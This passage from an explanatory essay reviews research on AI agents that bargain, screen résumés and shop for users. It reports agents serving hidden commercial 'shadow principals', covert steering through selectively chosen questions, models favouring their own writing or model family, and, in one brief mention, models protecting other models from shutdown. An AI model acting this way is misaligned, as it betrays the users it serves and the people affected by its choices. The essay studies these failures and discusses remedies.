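*Choose Your Agent* also cannot show whether players would adopt a convention based on the AI label, such as agents asking more of humans and humans giving way, because the game's interface hid who was using AI. The results suggest that capable agents need not harm people who bargain by hand when nobody can tell who is using AI.

The players' preferences also bear on whether owners endorse what their agents do. When asked which kind of help they would want next time, 44 percent chose the advisor and only 19 percent chose the delegate, and many valued keeping control. They didn't know how well the model played and might have chosen differently if they had, but an owner can evidently profit from one arrangement and still prefer another.

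### Loyal agents that bargain badly

One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. His agent had formed a good idea of his taste from a short interview, but it made the trade because it didn't know he had that board, rather than because it was acting against his interests. *Project Swap* tested how well agents knew their owners by asking people to rank ten books and comparing their rankings with their agents'. After a five-minute chat, an agent put a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Anthropic concluded that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners.

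Agents can also make bad trades. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller negotiated how much of a product to order and what to pay, and the buyer knew more about demand. The agents knew the payoff formulas and had instructions to earn money for their side. Even so, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the strongest group never did.

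The reduction can account for some of this, since a contract that loses money for one firm may be very profitable for the other. But it can't account for the losses from delay, because no firm received that money. The agents took almost three rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. When each extra round reduced the value of a deal, the delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the greatest possible gain. The exact loss depends on how much value each round is assumed to remove, and the paper treats its assumption as a stress test.

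A stronger model doesn't always get its owner a larger share, either. Among OpenAI's models, a weaker one got its buyer a smaller share against the same seller, which agrees with Project Deal. The pattern didn't hold across developers, though. Alibaba's top Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the other developers' top models, the lowest share of the three. Someone who pays for a better agent may therefore get one that creates more value but leaves most of it to the other side.

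The level of patience set in each agent's prompt had the largest effect on the division. Differences in this setting explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. An owner can change the setting for free, although the best value depends on the model and on whether the agent is buying or selling. This mundane advantage would be easy to miss in a comparison of models alone.

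### A new kind of inequality?

Even if all this is a conflict between owners, it may be a serious one, partly because their agents compete directly, which Sharp and colleagues regard as new. A better agent can worsen another owner's terms, whereas a better spreadsheet usually takes nothing from someone with a worse one. Sharp and colleagues also compare running many agents at once to directing a workforce.

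Project Deal bears out the point about direct competition. It doesn't test the point about numbers, because everybody had a single agent.

People who could afford better lawyers and brokers have always got better terms from people who couldn't. AI agents change the cost of such representation, because a broker can handle only so many clients, while a firm can copy an agent and have it negotiate with thousands of customers at once. Sharp and colleagues expect developers to offer basic agents cheaply and charge more for reliable ones, which would leave the largest gaps in the most valuable uses. They also think a "good-enough" agent may cover most ordinary tasks where the gains from better models taper off.

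The low cost could also benefit ordinary people. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could give them help that mostly the wealthy now get from lawyers and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge, or move its owner's business to a cheaper service. Agents acting for many users could find out that the users share a complaint and organise them to leave together. In these examples, the opponent is a platform with far more information and bargaining power than any customer.

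This reply is compatible with the argument of Sharp and colleagues, because a person with a cheap agent can be worse off than a person with an expensive one and still do better than with no agent. Sharp and colleagues themselves mention agents that compare prices and flag deceptive ones. Neither paper has measured whether a customer's agent can keep up with a company's. Project Deal does not settle the question, because it had no market without agents for comparison, though 46 percent of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for such a service.

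A platform can also refuse to deal with its customers' agents. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* all restrict automated access in their terms of service. A US court issued a preliminary injunction in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, and according to *The Agentic Web*, a standard is emerging that requires an agent to have the platform's permission as well as its user's. A customer whose agent is shut out has to bargain personally, possibly against the platform's own agent. That customer would be unassisted, like Ruth, and the reduction would be right that the platform gains.

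### What changes when the conflict is between owners

If Celine has the weaker agent, she gets $38 for her bike instead of $65, whether one calls that AI bias or inequality between colleagues. But the remedy depends on which it is. A rule that agents must treat humans and AIs alike would not help her, because no humans took part in the bargaining.

The figures from Project Deal suggest that giving everyone a good agent, the obvious remedy, would cancel much of what an owner gains by upgrading alone. Replacing a Haiku seller with Opus raised the price by $2.68, and replacing a Haiku buyer with Opus lowered it by $2.45. If both sides upgrade, the price rises by 23 cents. There is also no clear sign that better models produced more trade overall. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. One of those three was also all-Opus, so this is weak evidence,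 but it fits the possibility that in mixed markets Opus took deals that Haiku would otherwise have made. If the stronger model costs extra, owners could pay its developer mainly to avoid falling behind, as in the town where everyone had to rent a delegate.

Equal budgets would not be enough either, since everyone in Project Deal started with $100 and the gap still appeared. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way for agents to allocate resources fairly. An auction with fixed rules would make the outcome depend less on haggling, though an agent could still bid badly.

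*The Agentic Web* focuses on access. It proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, that agents should identify themselves and whom they represent, and that platforms should be required to explain their restrictions and limit them to preventing concrete harm. These rules would help people who use agents that platforms now block. They would also make the AI label visible in every transaction, and agents would need that label to maintain a convention of discriminating against unassisted people. If such conventions turn out to be common, this visibility would be a drawback, and the proposals would need some protection against it.

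Bad bargaining by loyal agents calls for simpler measures. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends an automatic check that a contract is profitable before a weaker model can accept it. This would stop the worst deals but not the mediocre ones. Owners can't be relied on to catch those, since the people represented by Haiku didn't notice they were getting less. Customers who don't notice a loss won't switch providers because of it, so competition may not fix the problem.

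A consumer group or a regulator could look for it, however, by giving two models the same instructions and running the sale several times with each. They could then tell Celine how much her agent was costing her. Nobody can run this test on a human broker, who can't go back and repeat last week's negotiation with a different level of skill.

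## Assistants that choose badly for the people they serve

Celine's agent got her a low price because it haggled badly, and a stronger model would have helped. An agent can also choose competently but by the wrong standard, as the buyer's agent in the numerical example did when it gave AI-written offers two units of extra credit. Researchers have found misspecified objectives of roughly this kind in real models. In two studies, models preferred text written by a language model, which looks a lot like AIs favouring AIs over humans. In a third, shopping assistants picked more expensive options for users whose data suggested they were rich.

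### A preference for AI-written descriptions

Economists study discrimination in hiring by sending employers matching applications under names that suggest different ethnic groups. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models by varying whether a seller or a language model wrote a product's sales pitch. For each of 109 products from a shopping site, GPT-4 reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and a language model wrote a new description from that list and the product's title. A model then read the two descriptions side by side and had to recommend one to a client. Neither description was labeled with its source.

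They repeated the test with 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each paper, the model wrote a new abstract from the full text, about as long as the original. For each film, it wrote a plot summary from only the title and year.

The AI-written text may simply be better, in which case an AI assistant is right to prefer it. To check, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants make the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what, and counted as bias only the amount by which models chose AI-written pitches more often than people did. The percentages below show how often each group chose the item with the AI-written text.

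| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

The gap for products is very large. People mostly preferred the sellers' own descriptions, so if GPT-4's were better, it was in a way that human readers couldn't see. In *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) allow that models may be "superhuman" shoppers but think a bias is more likely.

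The objection is stronger for papers and films. Most people also chose GPT-4's text, so some of the models' preference may reflect real quality, and the earlier version called the result for papers inconclusive for this reason. An abstract also shows how a paper's authors write, so its style may be some evidence about the paper. The film summaries may also differ in content, because GPT-4 wasn't given the plot and had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training.

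The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Only six people judged each set of items, and they weren't choosing anything for themselves. They could also answer that they had no preference, while the models had to pick, which probably lowers the human percentages a little. However, the study may understate the models' preference. Several models tended to pick whichever item came first, which can hide a preference even though every pair appeared in both orders. If a model picked the first item in 80 percent of cases regardless of who wrote it, and the AI-written item in 90 percent of the rest, it would choose AI-written text only 58 percent of the time overall.

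All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. A more lasting limitation is that both descriptions were of the same product, so a client who followed the recommendation would have got the same thing either way. The client loses only if the products differ and the writing leads the assistant to choose the worse one. Laurito and colleagues infer that this would happen in a real market, but they did not measure it.

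### Résumés written by the employer's model

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025; revised June 2026) reports a later and larger test, using 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations wrote before language models came into wide use. Each résumé included a short summary of the applicant's strengths. Language models wrote a new summary from the rest of each résumé, which stayed the same. Each model then chose whether its own summary or the applicant's was stronger.

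They measure bias as the rate at which a model picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the applicant's. After a statistical adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a bias of 82 percentage points, equivalent to picking its own summary 91 percent of the time and the applicant's 9 percent. The five larger general-purpose models with the strongest bias scored between 67 and 82 points, so each would pick its own summary at least five times in six. The smallest model did not prefer its own summaries.

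Xu and colleagues also hired 18 people to judge which summaries were better. Three models consistently chose their own summaries even when these judges preferred the applicant's. This is more direct evidence against the "better text" objection than an overall comparison with human choices, because it isolates the cases where people thought the AI-written text was worse. The numbers are again small, with three judges for each comparison. The preference also persisted, though it was usually weaker, when a model only polished what the applicant had written.

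To estimate the effect on jobs, they simulated shortlists. Five applicants each appeared twice in a pool of ten, once with a summary they had written and once with one written by the employer's model, and the model picked four for interview. The AI-written versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Sales and accounting had the largest gaps, and agriculture and the car trade had some of the smallest.

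A real employer might see a smaller effect, because in the main comparisons the models read only the two summaries and had no job to fill. A recruiter's system would also consider qualifications and experience. In addition, the models tested are now old.

The evidence that applicants do better with some AI help than with none is much stronger than the evidence that they need the *same* model as the employer. When both summaries came from models, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but much less after the adjustment for quality. None of the preferences between models was statistically significant when human judgements were the benchmark.

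### A rule that nobody chose

In both studies, sellers and applicants who use AI to write would gain, and those who write for themselves would lose. An accountant who misses an interview because a rival's summary came from GPT-4o has lost it to that rival, not to GPT-4o. The reduction is therefore right as a description of who gains and who loses.

But the model's principal is the employer, who gains nothing from a preference for GPT-4o's phrasing and may miss a better accountant because of it. The applicant who benefits is the other party to the hire, and may not know the preference exists. Nobody asked for it, and most employers would presumably reject it if they knew. It comes with the model, so changing employers wouldn't remove it.

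This can make a shared model worse for an applicant than a prejudiced recruiter. Recruiters differ in the phrasing they dislike, but if most employers in a city screen with the same model, an applicant who writes in the wrong style meets the same obstacle at each one. The economist Gary Becker argued that perfect competition gradually removes the effects of discrimination. The usual explanation is that unprejudiced employers profit by hiring the good workers whom others turn away. This requires that some employers don't share the bias. Laurito and colleagues cite Becker's argument but point to later models in which discrimination lasts because markets have frictions or people reason imperfectly.

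The remedy also depends on the cause. If the only problem were that some people have AI and others don't, the natural solution would be to give everyone a writing assistant. Laurito and colleagues call the price of this help a "gate tax" and argue that it is unfair even to those who pay it, because they are paying to avoid discrimination. Once everyone pays, nobody has an advantage over anyone else, as in the town where everyone rented a delegate.

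Fixing the evaluator is more direct. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written a résumé. This cut the bias of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Combining each model's vote with the votes of two very small models reduced the bias to 30 points or less for all three models tested. But the small models, which cast two of the three votes, may judge candidates poorly, so an employer would want to check the shortlist's quality as well as its fairness.

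Laurito and colleagues leave open whether this is a bias against humans as such. People's writing often carries signs of their class, nationality or first language, and AI-written prose mostly lacks them. If models rate writing lower because of those signs, some of the apparent bias against humans is ordinary prejudice against particular groups, and those groups would bear most of the harm.

### Assistants that spend more for the rich

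The hiring model unintentionally serves its employer badly because of a preference about other people's text. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) examines assistants that use information about their own users in ways that can work against those users.

Priyanshu and colleagues invented 32 people, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, neighbourhood and recent life events. Each Alex asked an assistant for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The assistant searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. Depending on the condition, it could look up Alex's profile, read some or all of ten emails, or learn nothing about Alex. They ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models and compared the average price of the options the assistant recommended to rich and poor versions of Alex.

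Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to rich users than to poor ones. With access to the user's profile, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap for flights, at $198, and the largest of any Claude model for insurance, at $284 a month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had gaps of $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. The effect came mostly from recommending more expensive options to the rich. On average, assistants with the profile recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for the rich and $51 cheaper for the poor than assistants without it did. For insurance, the differences were $172 more for the rich and $14 less for the poor.

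Whether this is bad for Alex depends on what Alex wants. A rich traveller who says only "find me a flight" may well prefer a direct one in a better cabin, and a human assistant who booked it would be doing the job properly. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether users would have been happier with the cheaper options.

The clearest failure came when Alex asked for the *cheapest* flight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the rich Alex and $128 to the poor one, a gap of $208. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, the other two models with reported results for this request. The large gap therefore comes from one fairly old model, but all three gaps should have been zero, because the cheapest flight is the same for everybody. The assistants rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price.

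Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone like Alex. The objective would then be misspecified, because the model would be following the user's supposed tastes instead of the request. This explanation fits their finding that a dollar limit worked much better than a word like "cheapest". When users named a maximum price, the gap came close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

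Hiding the financial part of the profile from the assistant removed most of the gap, but hiding Alex's job increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Models could also infer Alex's wealth from a tax notice or a message about a second home. Claude Opus 4.8 had a larger flight gap when it read just two emails ($248) than when it read all ten ($59), possibly because models tended to open the financial emails first and the other emails then weakened their effect.

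However, a model can have this information without acting on it. GPT-5-nano looked up Alex's finances in 87 percent of trials, but its flight gap was only $13.

The study has clear limits. The users and emails were synthetic, each Alex was either rich or poor, and every trial was a single request. Some models also invented options that weren't in the catalogue, so Priyanshu and colleagues left out five of the 39 combinations of model and task.

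The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that an assistant like this can become a silent accomplice of sellers. If the rich Alex really bought a ticket for $208 more than necessary, the airline would receive the money, though it would spend some of it on providing a better seat. So a human gain could still match much of the human loss, as the reduction requires. But no airline took part in the study or instructed the assistants, and the person who loses is the one the assistant works for. The assistants also treated some of their users differently from others, which is not a bias against humans in favour of AIs.

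### Hidden principals

Sometimes a company wants an assistant to choose badly for its user. Suppose the bicycle shop pays the provider of Omar's agent €10 for every sale, and the agent now stops haggling at €460 instead of €450. Omar loses €10, the shop owner still keeps €450, and the provider gains €10. The discrimination still reduces to a conflict between the people AI agents serve, but the gain goes to the provider rather than to Omar, who thinks the agent is his.

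Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call such parties "shadow principals" and the agents that serve them "double agents". Search engines and social media have long raised the same worry, but users hand over more of the decision to agents, so they see less of what they might have chosen. Stocker and Lehr also expect the incentive to grow. Advertisers pay websites for human attention, which is worth less if agents do the browsing. Some of the money may go to AI developers instead, in return for influence over what their agents recommend. Users without the skill or money to build or adapt their own agent would be the most exposed.

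*Straight to the Product* (2026), a study of online shoppers, provides some early evidence of what such influence could be worth. It looked at days when someone opened a product page at a store that an AI assistant had named while recommending a specific product. On 44 percent of those days, the shopper viewed a product from the assistant's answer. When the researchers instead compared the products viewed with a similar answer given to another shopper, the match fell to 1.5 percent. Only 8 percent of the matching products had come up earlier in the shopper's own messages, so most people weren't just looking up something they had already named.

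The traffic is modest in absolute terms, at about two visits to a named product's page for every 100 answers, and some of those shoppers might have found the product anyway. But a seller who pays for a recommendation would get unusually well-targeted visits, and an agent that completes the purchase itself wouldn't need the shopper to click.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), uses Amazon's shopping agent to illustrate the conflict of interest. The agent can buy products from other companies' sites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has reasons to keep customers there, to collect data about what they buy elsewhere, and perhaps to favour its advertisers. According to the brief, customers aren't told how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. The brief presents no evidence that the agent steers anyone, so the case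 shows only that Amazon has a motive and an opportunity.

It can even be unclear whom an AI agent represents. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a legal position paper, gives the example of a traveller who tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The traveller gives the instructions and gets the ticket, but is legally at best a third party dealing with the airline's representative. The traveller may mistake this agent for a personal assistant.

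The same paper argues that no AI agent has undivided loyalty, because the companies that train, host and adapt a model all set rules that can override the user's. Some of those rules are worth having. For example, a company's safety rules may be why an agent refuses to lie to Ruth about competing bids, even if the shop owner tells it to. A company that sets such rules is a hidden principal only if it profits, at the user's expense, when the agent departs from the user's instructions.

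### Telling steering from a defect

To test for a hidden principal, researchers can change who stands to profit and keep everything else the same. Finding out who profits isn't enough, because an airline would profit from Gemini's recommendations to the rich Alex even if the airline had no influence on them.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests whether an assistant can subtly steer a purchase through what it asks. The experiment uses two products and an invented user whose preferences are fixed in advance. One version of the assistant is told to ask a useful question. Another is told that the platform benefits from a sponsored product but that it should remain helpful. A third is told to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and leave out its competitor's. A separate model then chooses a product without being told which one is sponsored, so the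 assistant can influence the choice only through its question and the user's honest answer.

For example, suppose two laptops cost the same. The sponsored one scores 9 out of 10 for battery life and 4 for its screen, the other scores 4 and 9, and both score 6 for weight. For the user, the screen counts for 50 percent of the decision, battery life for 30 percent and weight for 20 percent. By the study's scoring rule, the sponsored laptop is worth 0.59 to this user and the other 0.69. The assistant asks, "Does battery life or weight matter more to you?" The user truthfully answers that battery life does, and a model given only this answer will probably choose the sponsored laptop. Every statement in the exchange was true, and a transcript would look harmless. Someone could detect the steering only by comparing the assistant with the neutral one, or by noticing that the question it asks most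 often changed whenever the sponsor did.

This reasoning suggests that the assistants' choices in *Et Tu, Brute?* reflect a defect. The catalogues had no sponsor, the researchers wrote the assistants' instructions themselves, and they ran the Qwen models on their own equipment. Models from competing companies also tended to agree on which versions of Alex should get the more expensive options. It's hard to think of a commercial interest shared by all those companies that would have shaped their models this way. Something common to how companies train models is a more likely cause, though Priyanshu and colleagues don't identify it.

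The hiring results also seem more likely to be a side effect of training than a deliberate commercial choice, although a company that sells both a screening model and a writing assistant would profit if the first favoured the customers of the second. DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries fits that motive, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and OpenAI would hardly build a model to promote a competitor. Models from several companies also favoured AI-written text in general, perhaps because models process text more easily, or treat it as more reliable, when it resembles what they would write. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model's ability to recognise its own output plays a part.

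Behavioural tests alone can't show whether an assistant's bad choices are a defect or a policy, because a defect can become a policy without any change in the software. Suppose a travel company discovers that its assistant ignores requests for the cheapest flight, notices that commissions have risen, and decides to leave it unchanged. The recommendations are the same, but now the company has chosen them. Showing this takes internal evidence, such as the assistant's instructions, the commission contracts, and records of what the company tested and when. An employer that has read Xu and colleagues' study and still hasn't tried a one-line instruction against the bias is in a similar position, though it mostly harms itself and its applicants.

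### Loyalty, care and disclosure

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, separates the two kinds of failure. A human agent owes a duty of *loyalty*, which forbids taking secret profits or serving conflicting interests. An estate agent who takes money from the other side breaches it. The agent also owes a duty of *care*, which requires reasonable competence, and an estate agent who forgets to pass on an offer breaches that duty. Omar's agent with its €10 commission looks like a problem of loyalty, while the assistant that misreads "cheapest" looks like a problem of care.

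Software can't owe either duty, because it isn't a legal person and has no assets from which to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore propose that US law place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. Their version has four parts:

- Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
- They would not let an agent steer users to their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the user.
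- They would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything except carrying out the user's instructions.
- They would need the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The duty would apply only while an agent uses authority that a user has delegated to it. It would begin in fields such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties.

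Disclosure is the mildest of these measures and has some basis in current US rules, which require people who endorse products to reveal connections that could affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure isn't enough for agents. A notice about referral fees helps a customer who can compare the recommended hotel with the alternatives, but a customer whose agent has already booked the hotel may never learn what the alternatives were.

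Enforcement has the same difficulty, because the overcharged customer doesn't know about the overcharge and €10 isn't worth a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore call for companies to report serious failures to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, instead of leaving enforcement to private lawsuits. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026 would have providers register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider in ways that harm the user. It was still a discussion draft in August.

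*Agents Aren't Agents* is more sceptical about borrowing from agency law. The threat of a lawsuit can make a human agent behave, but it has no direct effect on a model. Companies can also use their terms of service to limit their liability or keep disputes out of court. These are good reasons to write the duty into a statute that companies can't override by contract. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree that existing law is unlikely to impose the duty on developers without new legislation or regulation. The sceptics also worry that complete loyalty to the user would produce agents that carry out illegal or harmful orders. A rule against undisclosed conflicts of interest avoids most of this problem, because a company could still make its agent refuse such orders.

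A duty of loyalty would work well for Omar's €10. It would help less with the rich Alex's flight, because there was no commission to disclose and no partner to favour. The rule on data might help, but a company could reply that the assistant read Alex's emails to carry out the request. Requiring assistants to follow clear instructions, or companies to test for this failure before release, would address the problem more directly.

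A duty of loyalty would do almost nothing for the applicant who wrote her own résumé, because the duty is to the screening model's user, and that is the employer. To protect applicants like her, Xu and colleagues propose requiring employers to disclose that they screen with AI and what safeguards they use, and having outside auditors test whether the model favours its own writing. These rules protect people on the other side of an agent's decision, which loyalty rules are not designed to do. Making agents more loyal to their owners wouldn't lower Ruth's price either, because she is also on the other side.

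## Experiments that label a counterpart human or AI

Ruth may have paid €20 more than Omar because the shop's agent knew it was dealing with a person. The studies of résumés and product descriptions can't show whether agents treat people worse for being human, because nobody told the models who had written each text. Other researchers have tested this more directly by telling a model that its counterpart is a human or an AI and keeping everything else the same. The model in these experiments usually has no owner who would profit if it treated humans or AIs worse. When a model without such an owner still treats one group worse, it can't be doing so to give one person an advantage over another.

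### Points for agents and points for people

People tend to favour their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran the standard test for this with 64 AI agents in two groups. An agent divided points between two recipients by picking one of 13 options. These ranged from very good for one recipient to very good for the other, and each step that helped one hurt the other. The experiment used three versions of the options, because favouritism might depend on how much the other recipient lost for each point the favoured one gained.

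The agents chose options near the middle when both recipients belonged to the same group. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the agents leaned towards that recipient in all three versions. This bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

Despite the paper's title, a plain human label protected people from the agents' bias. If AI agents simply preferred AIs to people, that bias should have been strongest when the two groups were also divided into AIs and humans.

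Wang and colleagues think models have absorbed favouritism towards one's own group from human writing, but have also learned a norm of treating people well, which restrains the favouritism when they recognise a person. On this account, the protection depends on what the agent believes about its counterpart, and the researchers found that it can fail when the agent is unsure. Agents often have little evidence of whether they are dealing with a person. Ruth types her offers into the same chat window that Omar's agent uses, and the shop's agent may have no reliable way to tell them apart.

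Chen's work on teams with arbitrary names gives a reason to doubt how deep the favouritism goes. Wang and colleagues' agents lost nothing by giving points away, and Chen found the largest effects of a team name in tasks like that. Chen also changed the wording of such a task one phrase at a time. With the original wording, over half of the replies gave one side all ten points. Deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way cut this to a quarter, and letting the agent keep points for itself cut it to zero. Chen interprets this to mean that choosing between two teams with nothing to lose invites a model to act out its membership. That may explain much of the favouritism between groups of agents, but it doesn't explain why the human label removed it, since the agents had nothing to lose in that condition either.

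There is some older evidence that models treat people better than AIs. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. In a 2024 experiment with this game by Xie and colleagues, most language-model agents sent less money to AI counterparts than to human ones.

### Whose mistakes a model copies

An agent can also believe people more or less readily than AIs. Suppose a buyer's agent has a fair idea of what a used bicycle is worth, then sees seven other valuations that agree with each other but are wrong. How much they sway the agent may depend on whether they came from people or from AIs.

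Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this with 12 models and nine sets of questions that each had one correct answer. A model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer, and the researchers counted how often it gave up its own answer for theirs. Without any labels, this happened 13.3 percent of the time. With labels, the percentages were:

| Kind of label | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
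|---|---|---|
| Blue or green team | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Model family | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8 |

In the last row, the model's own group is AI assistants and the other group is people. The rise from 13.3 to 17.4 percent is statistically significant, but the fall to 11.8 is not. The models therefore put some extra trust in AIs but showed no clear sign of distrusting people. By contrast, they strongly discounted a majority from the green team.

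Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may explain the exception. They also point out that the models may have already assumed unlabelled participants were human, in which case the human label would have added no information.

If a buyer's agent believes seven mistaken AIs, the buyer pays too much for the bicycle. The seller gains, but the agent works for the buyer, so this is again a misspecified objective rather than loyal service. Giving AIs extra trust could be especially unwise when they all run on the same model, because they are then likely to make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weak evidence.

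When the models' own group was wrong and a lone member of the other group gave the right answer, the models followed the wrong majority more often than they did without that dissenter, 21.4 percent of the time on average across the three kinds of label. In the classic experiments with people, by contrast, one dissenter cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. The increase among the models was smallest for the human and AI labels, so a person who corrects a group of AIs would probably push them toward the wrong answer less than a member of the green team who corrects another team.

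These results come from models that answered immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason first, they followed an unlabelled wrong majority half as often, and the human and AI labels no longer made a significant difference. An agent that reasons before buying may therefore not be influenced by these labels.

### Favouring one's own model family

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how models treat each other at work. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another party, for that party's own sake. They placed five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in seven settings. In one, an agent has just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives up places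 in the queue. In another, an agent manages a second agent that receives abusive comments on its code, and the researchers recorded whether the manager comforted it.

Claude showed behaviour that looked like welfare regard 38 percent of the time across the settings, and the other models showed it between 27 and 32 percent of the time.

Claude and Google's Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family than for models of other families, while xAI's Grok showed less. To find out whether Claude was responding to the other model's name or its behavior, Cassel and colleagues switched the names in a setting where Claude could share resources with another agent. GPT-5.5 under the name Opus 4.8 got resources 51 percent of the time, while Opus 4.8 under the name GPT-5.5 got them 15 percent of the time. The name had a large effect, and the underlying model had no significant effect.

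Claude rated the two models as about equally capable, so it doesn't seem to have thought Opus would make better use of the resources. When it shared with an agent called Claude, it mostly said this was efficient, and when it refused an agent with another name, it mostly said it had to focus on its own task. An owner who read these explanations would probably find them sensible and discover the bias only by comparing many cases.

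Every recipient in these tests was an AI, so they can't show whether Claude would favour another AI over a person. Cassel and colleagues are also careful about motives. A model that comforts another may be following human manners or assuming that the two share a goal, without any concern for the other's welfare. (They also cite research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown.)

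The people the agents serve can still lose. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to customers represented by Claude. The customers with GPT are worse off, and the lender gains nothing and may turn away good borrowers. Customers with Claude may gain if the lender has a limited amount to lend. Anthropic would also gain if borrowers noticed the pattern and switched to Claude, even though nobody at the company had steered the lender's agent.

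### Having a disposition without having an interest

In the experiment, Claude gave up resources to agents called Claude and got nothing back. This preference looks like a *disposition*, a tendency to respond to something in a particular way, rather than an *interest*, which would require Claude to have something that depends on how those agents fare. Similarly, a waiter may be friendlier to customers who speak with the accent of his home town, perhaps without knowing it, even though he doesn't earn more when people from that town do well.

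These results therefore don't refute step 4 of the defender's argument, because they don't show that AI agents have a class interest. Chen's agents weren't even attached to a particular team. After Chen moved them to a new one, 14 of 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers with the new team's label over strangers with the old team's label. Chen concludes that these agents have no fixed loyalty, only a habit of doing what they have seen their group do.

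But a class convention doesn't require a class interest, and even a weak disposition can help to start one, as the demand game with 10 units shows. Suppose that 73 percent of counterparts, among both people and AIs, ask for 3 and the rest ask for 5. That is just above the share at which demanding 7 yields more than demanding 5, so a faithful delegate demands 7 from everyone and averages 5.11 instead of 5.

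Now give the delegate a slight disposition in favour of AIs, so that it counts each unit an AI counterpart receives as if it were worth a fifth of a unit to its own owner. Its choice then looks like this:

| Delegate's demand | Owner's average | Counterpart's average | Delegate's score if the counterpart is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.54 | 5.71 |
| 7 | 5.11 | 2.19 | 5.55 |

With people, the delegate considers only its owner's average and still demands 7, but it now demands 5 with AIs. This reduces its owner's result by 0.11 units per meeting with an AI, or about 2 percent, which few owners would notice. The difference for the other side is much larger, with people averaging 2.19 units and the owners of AI counterparts averaging 3.54.

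If every delegate has this disposition, learning widens the gap. People find that delegates always demand 7 from them, so those who held out for 5 do better by asking for 3. AI counterparts find that delegates accept an even split, so they stop asking for 3. At that point, even a delegate without the disposition would demand 7 from people and 5 from AIs, because those demands would get it the most. The convention would remain even if a developer removed the disposition from its models. A disposition this small would be enough to provide the initial push that Weisbuch's model requires.

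But it is enough only when the two demands are almost equally profitable. If 90 percent of counterparts gave way, demanding 7 would bring the owner 6.3 units on average, and the delegate would demand less only if it valued a unit for an AI counterpart more than two and a half times as much as a unit for its owner.

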